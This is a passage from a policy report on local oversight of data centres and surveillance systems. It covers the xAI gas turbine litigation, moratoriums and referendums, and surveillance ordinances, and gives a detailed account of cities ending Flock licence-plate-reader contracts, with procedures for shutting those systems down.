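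About 116,000 people live in the affected area, and 76 percent of them are Black. Two-thirds of the residents live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor is 25 km away.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the fleet causes 4.4 early deaths a year, or 8.5 if they use a newer study of how particles affect health. Both figures come from a model and depend on an estimate that the fleet emits 1,900 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year. WPLN News cites emissions estimates more than twice as high, probably because they assume that the turbines run more of the time. The model includes only deaths from particles that form out of nitrogen oxides, and not other harm such as childhood asthma.

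Turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) produced 78 percent of the fleet's electricity and 98 percent of its nitrogen oxides. Fitting SCR to all of them would prevent about 88 percent of the estimated deaths. On a new turbine, the harm SCR avoids is worth about 1.5 times its cost over 30 years, but only about 18 percent of its cost over one year at one site. A regulator who assesses each "temporary" stay separately will therefore find SCR too expensive every time, even though the turbine keeps polluting at its next site.

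On-site gas power is not necessarily more harmful than grid power, which comes partly from coal. When Qiang and colleagues also counted sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the on-site gas fleet did about as much harm per MWh as the grid. It would do less harm with selective catalytic reduction (SCR).

In court, xAI argued that it had relied on the Mississippi regulator. The Justice Department supported the company, saying that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. In October 2026 it also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a ruling that the department can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and held that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).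 She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its view, but said that view did not bind the court. The NAACP is seeking pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

In March 2026, a month before the NAACP sued, Mississippi permitted a permanent gas plant on the same site, and that permit does require SCR and continuous monitoring. A city can avoid much of this trouble by not letting a data centre open until its whole power supply has permits, including any plant across a border.

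### Dublin's conditions

Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015, and most of them are near Dublin. The national grid operator responded by largely refusing new connections in the area. In 2024 South Dublin County Council rejected a Google data centre because the grid lacked capacity and the plan included too little renewable power on site.

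In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator set the conditions under which new data centres can go ahead. Each must have generation or storage that can match its demand and, after a transition period, get at least 80 percent of its yearly electricity from new Irish renewables. A developer in Dublin therefore knows the conditions before building, whereas in Memphis the arguments about permits began after the turbines were running.

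The Irish approach has weaknesses too. Consumption kept growing during the freeze because data centres with older contracts continued to expand. A rule that requires generation may also bring more gas engines into the city, so it needs strict emission limits.

### The moratoriums and referendums of 2026

Many American communities have temporarily stopped issuing permits for data centres, a measure called a moratorium. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, counted 54 local moratoriums in July 2026. That same week, Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) put the number at 100 or more. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or a permanent ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*.

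The counts differ because some include failed attempts and permanent bans, and because no tracker covers every township. A Georgia Tech tracker lists almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia. The national count of 54 is too low unless nearly three-quarters of the country's moratoriums are in that state.

Montgomery County, Maryland, put an 18-month stop on permits for data centres that need at least 25 MW. The county counts the combined demand of grouped facilities, which keeps a developer from avoiding the limit by splitting one project into several small ones. Charlotte, North Carolina, paused new projects for 150 days. New York's governor suspended state environmental permits for up to a year for sites of 50 MW or more. Maine's legislature also passed a pause, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project with strong local support.

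In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Williams (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, reports that data centres lost all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, according to Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*. In Illinois, nearly 80 percent voted no in Joliet and 83 percent in Chouteau Township.

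Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts advisory questions, such as Joliet's, together with binding bans and zoning votes. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so the 40 out of 41 figure exaggerates the opposition elsewhere. That opposition is still substantial. Watten and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly 70 percent of Americans opposed a data centre near them.

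The best argument for a pause is that a council without rules has little basis for refusing a bad project, and a data centre will stand for decades. Montgomery County wants to use the time to study electricity rates and the Potomac River. Robert Montejo, a lawyer for developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoriums create uncertainty and send projects to competing places. He is probably right, but a city that doubts the benefits of data centres may not mind losing the projects.

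Brookings makes the more useful objection that a pause does nothing about sites already running or under construction, and achieves little unless officials use it to gather data, consult residents and write lasting rules. Maryland's legislature failed to create a register of data centres' energy and water use, so Montgomery County could reach the end of its 18-month pause without the figures it was waiting for, unless it demands them itself. A city that adopts a moratorium should publish a list of the questions it wants answered, with a person responsible and a deadline for each.

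### Zoning, tariffs, disclosure and agreements

Zoning is the tool most cities already control. At least 28 local governments in the National League of Cities' tracker have passed ordinances on data centres, many of which change zoning rules. Frankfurt, one of Europe's largest data centre locations, has confined new data centres to designated areas since 2022. Zoning works well for controlling height, noise and distance from homes, but it cannot lower electricity bills.

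Special electricity tariffs can protect other customers from paying for lines that a data centre requests but never uses. In 2025 Ohio's regulator made new data centres above 25 MW pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests to the utility, AEP Ohio, then fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW. This drop is the clearest evidence that any of these tools changes what developers do, although the tariff probably removed speculative requests more than real projects. The tariff also does not address data centres' effect on wholesale prices. Most cities would have to ask a state or national regulator for such a tariff.

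Since 2024 the EU has required data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their electricity and water use, heat reuse and share of renewable energy every year. But the public sees only national and EU totals, so residents cannot look up a local site. Many operators did not report in the first round, and there is little evidence yet that reporting has reduced consumption. A city can get more disclosure by making publication of each site's figures a condition of the permit.

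Under a community agreement, a developer provides local benefits in exchange for approval. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million for digital inclusion, transport and other programmes, along with hiring and wage targets. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, even a 25 MW site would earn $15 million in about three weeks, so a city has room to ask for more. An agreement does not guarantee public consent, and Joliet's voters said no despite having one. Memphis also has an agreement, and its case shows that an agreement does not replace an air permit.

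### Conditions for a 25 MW site

If a developer applies to build the 25 MW data centre in the example city, the city could ask for the following before it votes.

| Issue | What the developer provides | Condition in the permit |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | The grid operator's study of the connection point | No opening until the upgrades are finished, at the developer's expense |
| Water | Expected use on the hottest day of a dry year | A daily limit, and treated wastewater where possible |
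| Air | A list of every generator and turbine, including rented ones | One emission limit for the whole site, SCR on any turbine, and a monitor that starts a year before opening |
| Noise | Night-time measurements before construction | A limit at the nearest homes that covers low-frequency hum |
| Money | Jobs and tax revenue after tax breaks | Repayment if they fall short |
| Heat | Temperature and amount available each month | A connection point, if a heating network is near |
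| Disclosure | The names of the owner and main customer | Monthly electricity and water use, published for the site |

The city should be suspicious if the developer won't name the customer, describes turbines as temporary, or applies for 24 MW when the threshold is 25 MW. Once the data centre opens, inspectors should compare the generators on site with the permitted list at least once a year. In Southaven, the state counted more than twice as many generators as the company had previously acknowledged.

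## Giving councils and residents control, and ending a system that fails

A data centre is hard to remove once built, but a council can switch off cameras or software within a day if it has the legal power to do so and a regular occasion to use that power. Many councils have neither. The police may have bought the system with a grant, or the council may have approved it years ago and not had to review it since.

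| Tool | Who decides | When | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance ordinance | The council, usually after advice from a residents' board | Before purchase, and in some cities every year | Yes, if a majority uses it |
| Algorithm register | Nobody; staff publish the entries | Usually after launch | None |
| Expert council | The city government, after hearing the experts | When the city asks for advice | None |
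| UN-Habitat guidelines | Governments that choose to follow them | While they write a policy | None |
| Contract renewal | The council or the police, depending on local purchasing rules | When the contract ends | Yes |
| State restriction | A governor, legislature or state agency | At any time | Yes, on state roads or for state money |

### Surveillance ordinances in Oakland, Seattle and San Diego

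A surveillance ordinance is a local law that requires a public vote before a city agency acquires or uses surveillance technology. Under Oakland's 2018 ordinance, a department submits an impact report and a draft use policy to the Privacy Advisory Commission, a board of residents that gives its advice in public. The council may then approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and the harm to civil liberties. The department must report on its use of the technology every year.

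The procedure has changed decisions. In 2019 Oakland's council banned city departments from using facial recognition, with the commission's support. But the commission has no veto, and in December 2025 the council approved a two-year contract for Flock Safety cameras against its advice.

Seattle's 2017 ordinance works in much the same way, with public comment and a working group that assesses the effect on civil liberties. In 2024 the city dropped a planned gunshot detection system during its review, though either budget pressure or the objections could explain that decision. It went ahead with street cameras and software for a police control room, against the working group's advice.

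Seattle's city employees also had trouble recognising what the law covered. Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability*, found that they did not always realise that a technology under review relied on algorithms. A council that reads their report might approve a camera without knowing about the software that analyses its pictures. The form should therefore ask what the software detects, instead of whether the product "uses AI".

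Reviews are slow as well. Seattle's council was still voting in 2022 on technologies the city was already using when the ordinance passed. San Diego had hundreds of existing technologies to review within a year, and in 2023 the council gave departments three more years. A city with this problem should start by reviewing systems that identify people or vehicles and leave office door cameras until last.

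Councils rarely refuse a technology outright, but this does not prove that an ordinance has failed, because a department may drop a weak proposal or narrow it before the vote. Comparing the first draft of each policy with the final one is more informative. If the retention period, the permitted uses and the number of cameras never change, the review is probably a formality.

Exemptions can weaken an ordinance further. Most ordinances let police use unapproved technology in an emergency, which is reasonable if they have to report it within days. San Francisco voters went much further in March 2024 and let police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval. By then a department has trained its officers and has successful cases to show, which makes refusal much harder.

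The most useful improvement would be to make every approval expire after a year. Opponents of a technology now need six votes on San Diego's nine-member council to end its use if the mayor objects. With yearly expiry, supporters would need five votes to continue it. A department that failed to deliver its yearly report would also lose its approval automatically, which would give it a strong reason to report on time.

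### Algorithm registers in Helsinki and Amsterdam

Helsinki and Amsterdam opened public algorithm registers in September 2020. For each system, staff describe its purpose, its data, how people supervise it and whom residents can contact. Readers can send comments, but neither city has to do anything in response.

There is no well-documented case of either register stopping a system. The registers help indirectly, because journalists and councillors can't ask about a system until they know it exists. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) warned that such registers can amount to "ethics theater", in which a short list of mostly harmless tools makes a city look accountable while the systems that affect people's benefits or freedom get less attention.

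Compliance is poor where publication is voluntary. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2024 that central government bodies had entered only 5 percent of their AI systems in the national register, which cities use too. Entries can also be wrong, and Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, the abandoned welfare model, still is.

A city can fix most of this through its finance department. If staff cannot pay a software invoice without a register number, the supplier will remind them to write the entry. An auditor can also randomly pick 20 software invoices and 20 devices from the inventory and check whether each is in the register. The entry should give the date of the last test and the date permission ends, because a resident needs both to challenge the system.

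### Expert councils and the UN guidelines

Barcelona's 2021 strategy for ethical AI provided for an advisory council of independent experts on AI, ethics and digital rights. A city protocol sets out the checks staff should make at each stage, from the tender to the system's retirement. The experts can spot technical problems that a residents' board would miss, but the city government makes the decisions, and there is no well-known case in which the council stopped a system.

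An English example suggests why expert advice should be published. An ethics committee for West Midlands Police has published its papers and minutes since 2019. In 2020 these showed that a coding error had made a model for predicting serious violence look far more accurate than it was, and police did not use it. The police had found the error themselves, but without the committee the public might never have heard of it. A city that sets up such a council should publish every opinion before the vote and make officials answer it in writing. It should also let the experts choose what to examine, because officials are unlikely to send them the most embarrassing projects.

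The UN-Habitat Assembly adopted the *International Guidelines on People-Centred Smart Cities* in May 2025. Under the guidelines, governments should start from residents' needs, protect human rights, include people who lack internet access, and involve the public throughout. Nobody can enforce them, no agency checks compliance, and they are too recent to have a record of changing decisions. A resident can still use them in a public meeting, for instance by asking which local need a camera network meets and who identified that need. They are weak on the hardest part, which is what a council should do when residents disagree.

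### Sidewalk Toronto

Sidewalk Toronto is the best-known smart city project that sought consent after its main terms were settled. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public development agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a 12-acre lakeside site called Quayside. The company promised to spend US$50 million on planning and proposed timber towers, heated pavements, and sensors to measure traffic, energy use and how people used public space.

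Neither the agency nor the city had decided beforehand who would control the sensor data. A year later, Sidewalk Labs itself proposed an independent data trust. The trust would review every plan to collect "urban data" in the district, including the company's own, and would make de-identified data available to others by default.

Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner advising the company, resigned in October 2018. She wanted everyone who collected data to strip out identities at the sensor, and the company had told her it could not force other companies to do so. Other critics asked who would appoint the trust and how it would fit with existing privacy law. They also objected that a company was drafting the rules for its own business. These objections were sound. Residents could not have voted out the trust's members, even if it had treated applicants fairly.

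The full plan, published in June 2019, ran to more than 1,500 pages and covered 190 acres, nearly 16 times the original site. A residents' campaign had already formed to stop the project, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association had sued. That October, Waterfront Toronto made the company return to 12 acres and drop the data trust in favour of existing law.

Sidewalk Labs left on 7 May 2020, weeks before the agency's final vote. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, blamed "unprecedented economic uncertainty" and said the 12-acre project was no longer viable unless the company gave up core parts of the plan. The pandemic makes his explanation credible. But the project had lost most of its land, and therefore much of its likely income, before the pandemic, so public opposition probably contributed to the failure.

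The company had consulted thousands of people about matters such as heated pavements and building heights, but not about whether one company should plan a district and propose how to govern its data. A city can avoid this by having the council vote on data ownership, permitted sensors and the size of the site before it invites bids. Companies that dislike the terms can then decline to bid, which saves everyone a lot of time and money.

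### How American cities turned against plate readers

Plate readers spread through American cities with much less debate, and since 2025 many cities have changed their minds. Austin, Texas; Cambridge, Massachusetts; and Eugene, Oregon were among the earlier cities to leave Flock, the largest supplier. The main reasons were federal immigration searches and officers tracking people for private purposes.

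Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*, reports that the campaign group Secure Justice has counted more than 200 municipal terminations since 2021, nearly half of them (over 90) in August 2026.

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* counts suspensions and decisions not to renew as well as terminations, and it covers sheriffs and other institutions as well as cities. It dates each entry by the vote or announcement, not by when the cameras were turned off. Secure Justice campaigns against surveillance, and its founder, Brian Hofer, used to chair Oakland's privacy commission. None of this makes the surge doubtful, but a city that pauses its cameras and later resumes could stay in the total. Flock has reported more than 5,000 police agencies as customers, so 200 departures would be about 4 percent of them.

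Cities continued to leave Flock through the autumn. In Columbia, Missouri, the council voted five to two against renewing its contract after dozens of residents had urged it to leave (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*). Columbus, Ohio, will let its contract expire on 25 December, which *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (Focal News, 2026) attributes to broken trust after a year of misuse allegations. In Atlanta, where Flock has its headquarters, the mayor took a milder step in August and ordered a 30-day review of how the city uses the cameras, after reports of abuse by officers in the area.

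In Los Angeles, the Board of Police Commissioners voted in July to require public input and a commission vote before any new plate reader contract. This closes a gap that had let donated and borrowed cameras into the city without normal purchasing. But the mayor appoints the commissioners, so the rule guarantees a public decision without requiring the approval of elected councillors. In September, the commissioners approved a trial of Axon streetlight cameras that most of the city council then opposed.

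### Florida's highways and the Texas insurance fee

On 31 August 2026 Florida's transportation department barred all plate readers from state highways. Days earlier, Governor Ron DeSantis had said that a driver's trip to a roadside shop was "none of the government's damn business". The ban does not cover city streets, but Smalley reports that several sheriffs ended their contracts.

In 2023 the Texas legislature unanimously added $1 a year to car insurance policies to fight the theft of catalytic converters, exhaust parts that thieves sell for their metals. *How a $1 Texas insurance fee funded thousands of Flock cameras* (Runnels and Ford, 2026) traced at least $30 million of the proceeds to at least 3,200 Flock cameras. The Motor Vehicle Crime Prevention Authority, a small state agency, awarded at least 95 grants to local police for about 2,000 cameras and put another $15.9 million towards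 almost 1,200 cameras for the state police.

Smalley's claim that the agency "secretly siphoned" the money is too strong, because the chair of its board said at a recorded meeting in August 2023 that he hoped to "cover the entire state" with cameras. But Senator Carol Alvarado, who wrote the bill behind the fee, said that nobody had mentioned roadside cameras while it went through the legislature. When almost no one attends a public meeting, a decision made there can remain nearly as unknown as one made in secret.

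Governor Greg Abbott stopped state funding for Flock cameras on 28 August, after reporters had repeatedly asked his office for comment. He later told the transport department to pause new plate readers along state roads. In October the state comptroller, Don Huffines, extended the restriction to grants for any company's plate readers, according to *Texas bans use of state grant money for Flock cameras* (Rains, 2026).

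Councils then had to decide whether the cameras were worth their own money. Runnels (2026), in *Texas funding freeze forces cities to address Flock use*, found that at least 14 cities and counties had shut off more than 900 of them within a month. Plano, Robinson and Kendall County ended their contracts entirely, while Houston kept much of its network. Laredo's council voted seven to two to ask residents in May whether to spend $1 million a year on 165 cameras. The vote will not bind the council, but it will be the first time Laredo's residents are asked the question with the price included.

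Some of these shutdowns did not last. Runnels (2026) reports in *Flock is keeping state-funded cameras on in Texas* that Dallas decided to keep more than 300 cameras it had planned to remove, after Flock offered to pause payments for 90 days. Addison, New Braunfels and Johnson County accepted similar extensions. Some officials hoped that Abbott would restore the money after the November election. Rick Bailey, a Johnson County commissioner, attributed the freeze to "the fear of making the voters upset".

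He may be right, and this is the weakness of oversight through state action. It works faster than hundreds of separate council votes, but a governor can reverse it just as fast, and it does not depend on whether a particular city's cameras work. A free extension is also a poor reason to keep cameras, because it delays the bill without resolving any of the objections.

### The bills before the Texas legislature

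The next session starts in January 2027. Alvarado has filed a bill that would stop the authority from paying for roadside plate readers (Runnels, 2026, *Lawmakers propose banning Flock camera grants by Texas agency*). Three other bills filed that week would ban the cameras or require warrants, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the same reporting, *Texas Democrats File Bill to Ban State Flock Camera Grants* (2026). Other legislators have proposed giving the cameras a legal basis, which worries gun owners as well as privacy groups (Knighton, 2026, *Texas Bills Would Codify Flock Cameras in State Law*).

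The bills would do different things. Without grants, poor towns could not buy cameras, but rich suburbs still could. A warrant rule would limit searches of the archive, but the cameras would still record everyone. A law that authorises plate readers could improve matters if it set a short retention period, or make them worse if it stopped cities from adding stricter rules. Texas cities should check the bills for that restriction in particular.

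### Cities that renewed

Oklahoma City renewed its plate-reader contract with new conditions, and Cleveland and Carrollton, Texas, also kept their readers. Arguments for renewal are similar across the country. Police in Texas credit the cameras with reductions in crime, and the chair of the state authority, who is also Laredo's police chief, considers them useful against cross-border criminal organisations. The evidence that plate readers deter crime is weak, but they do find stolen cars, and a council may reasonably decide that this justifies keeping them.

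It is better to renew a system with conditions than without them, provided that the council can check them. An auditor cannot test a promise of "strict privacy protections", but can check whether readings that match nothing are deleted within 24 hours and whether every search has a case number. The council should also renew for only one year at a time, because a longer renewal would give up its main means of enforcing the conditions.

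### San Diego's second shutdown

San Diego switched off its first network of streetlight cameras in 2020, then approved 500 new ones with Flock plate readers in 2023 despite opposition from its Privacy Advisory Board. Under the city's surveillance ordinance, the council reviews its approvals every year and can change or cancel them. The council kept the plate readers in 2025, but on 16 November 2026 it voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw its approval.

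Three members who had supported the readers in 2025 changed sides. Stephen Whitburn did so in October, after months of protest. The other two followed when they learned that the police had used the system in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract, turn off ALPR cameras* (2026). The police replied that their policy allowed administrative investigations and that they had used plate readers in six. If so, the council had approved a policy broader than some of its members realised, which is a reason to list each permitted use.

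The yearly review mattered because it gave opponents a fixed date. The council president brought it forward from December once the news broke, and the council did not have to wait for the contract to end. At the same meeting, the council reapproved dozens of other police technologies. A council cannot examine that many systems properly in one evening, so it would do better to review a few at a time over the year.

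The council voted separately, five to two, to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras. Without this second vote, the police could have lost the plate readers but kept the video.

### Triggers set in advance

San Diego's members decided under pressure, a few days after a scandal. Agreeing in advance on what would end a system is fairer to everyone, including the police. The example city already has limits for wrong alerts in its one-year trial of 20 plate readers. The triggers below cover failures that an accuracy test cannot detect, and the numbers are again only examples.

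| Trigger | Who checks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The yearly report is over 30 days late | City clerk | Permission lapses until the council votes again |
| An agency has access that the council did not approve | Auditor | All outside sharing stops that day; the council reviews the system within a month |
| Auditors confirm three searches without a valid case in one year | Auditor | Searches stop until the council has seen a full audit |
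| The trial recovers fewer than 35 extra cars, half the expected number | Independent evaluator | Permission ends with the trial |
| A grant ends or the price rises by over 10 percent | Finance department | The council votes on the full cost before the city pays |

Someone outside the department that runs the system should check each trigger. The consequence has to follow automatically, because a rule that the council "may consider" a suspension gives it no new power.

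### Notice and cost

A city that ends a contract early may owe the rest of the fee. At Laredo's price of about $6,000 per camera a year, 20 cameras cost $120,000 a year. If the example city had signed for three years and left after one, it could owe up to $240,000 for cameras it no longer uses. It should sign for no longer than the trial, or insist on the right to leave with 30 days' notice and a refund of prepaid fees.

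The contract should also list the triggers as grounds for ending it without a penalty. American suppliers often accept a clause that lets a city leave if its council does not fund the contract, and this is useful as a last resort.

The notice has to reach the supplier in a form it cannot overlook, and it should state the date the cameras must stop. In Alexandria, Virginia, the police chief notified Flock on a Tuesday night in October, and the cameras were to be turned off that Friday (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*). KIRO 7's *City of Renton ends Flock camera contract* (2026) reports that Renton, Washington, paused its 24 cameras and covered them before removal. A cover costs very little and shows people in the street that the camera cannot record them.

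### Where cameras stayed on

A supplier may not cooperate when a city stops using its system, as happened in Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis. *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the council voted overwhelmingly in September 2026 to stop using Flock because of concerns about data privacy. A month later, the company still would not say when it would remove the hardware. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) reports that the police chief had his staff pull out the power cords.

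Flock then replaced one of the unplugged cameras, which it described as broken. According to *Flock Just Replaced a Camera My City Banned and Unplugged* (Feder, 2026), the police did not know about the replacement and sent staff to the site. Plymouth's cameras had once wrongly flagged Feder, so he is not a detached observer, but his account relies on the police chief as well as his own experience.

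The replacement may not have been deliberate. An unplugged camera looks the same as a faulty one to a remote maintenance team, and perhaps nobody had told the team about the cancellation. Either way, a camera the council has voted to stop using could start recording again without anyone in the city deciding that it should.

Slashdot's *Flock Reinstalled Its Cameras After Another City Canceled Its Contract* (2026) relays a report of reinstalled cameras in a city other than Plymouth. Hughes (2026), in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*, writes that police departments have resorted to unplugging or removing cameras themselves. A city should make sure in advance that it is allowed to do this. If the supplier owns the cameras, the contract should let the city disconnect them at any time, and take them down and store them if the supplier misses the removal date.

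### Shutting down, step by step

San Diego's shutdown has gone better so far. By noon on the day after the vote, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were closing the system down, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article republished by a group that campaigned against the cameras. That Friday, Flock confirmed it had disconnected its services. Ubicquia is to remove the camera hardware it supplied. Until then, the cameras stay on their poles, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026).

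A timetable for the example city could look like this.

| Deadline | Step | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the vote | Send written notice to the supplier, its maintenance team and its subcontractors | Signed receipt from each |
| Next day | Close all accounts but two; end sharing with other agencies | A test account fails to log in |
| Day 3 | Unplug or cover every camera | A dated photograph of each site |
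| Day 14 | Copy readings that belong to open cases | A list of case numbers |
| Day 30 | Delete all other readings | A signed statement that covers backups |
| Day 60 | Remove cameras, batteries and mounts | An inspection of every pole |
| Month 6 | Inspect again | No new devices and no data traffic |

Closing the accounts quickly also prevents a rush to save data. With a month's warning, some officers may download everything that might be useful one day, leaving a copy of the archive on their computers. In San Diego, evidence that police had already impounded stays in the case files, and the city plans to delete anything they had not downloaded before access ended. A strict cut-off like this could delete a reading that an open case needs. The two remaining administrators in the example city can therefore retrieve readings until day 14, but only for a case that was open before the vote.

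The city should delete the plate readings but keep the log of who searched for what. Raul Campillo, one of the San Diego members who changed sides, also demanded an audit to find out how far the police had misused the system, and auditors cannot do that without the log. Defendants may need it too, if a search led to their arrest. Until the audit and any court cases are over, the city should store the log where the police cannot alter it.

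Nobody can fully prove that no copies of the data remain, but a signed statement from the supplier is still worth having because the city can sue if it is false. The statement should name the systems, the backups and the date, and say whether the supplier used any of the data to train software. The city should also write to every agency that had access and ask what it downloaded. A dishonest agency could lie, but most of the remaining copies are probably in forgotten folders that an honest employee can find.

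### Removing or reusing the hardware

Cameras owned by the supplier go back to the supplier, but a city that owns its cameras may be tempted to keep them for counting traffic. Function creep starts with this kind of reuse, and residents who fought the cameras will not easily believe that the plate-reading software is gone. Keeping a camera up for a new purpose requires a new approval, and the first question is whether a simpler road sensor would do the job.

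Avoiding waste is a weak reason to leave the cameras in place. Making 20 replacements for use elsewhere would emit half a tonne, at 25 kg each, which is less than the whole example system emits in three days. Once staff have erased their stored data, the city can sell the cameras or move them indoors, for instance to watch a depot at night.

### Replacing one supplier with another

When a city leaves one supplier, others will offer to take over. Albany, California, had a replacement contract with Motorola ready as its Flock contract neared its end. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that the council rejected the replacement over privacy and immigration concerns, although it would have meant fewer cameras. Alexandria's council planned a discussion in November of rules for any future surveillance technology, and the vice mayor stressed that this was not a change of vendor.

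Changing suppliers makes sense if the old one broke its contract or had poor security. It does little about an outdated hot list, a five-year archive or an officer who looks up a former partner, because the city is responsible for those problems. A council can list its reasons for leaving and mark each one as a fault of the supplier, the city's rules or plate readers in general. If most of the reasons fall into the last two groups, a new supplier will not fix most of the problems.

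The wording of the decision matters for the same reason. A vote to "end the Flock contract" leaves the police free to sign with another company, unless an ordinance or a rule like the one in Los Angeles prevents it. A vote to end all plate reading covers every company, as well as cameras that a homeowners' association or shopping centre owns and shares with the police. The council can approve a new system later, but the police then have to explain in public what has changed.
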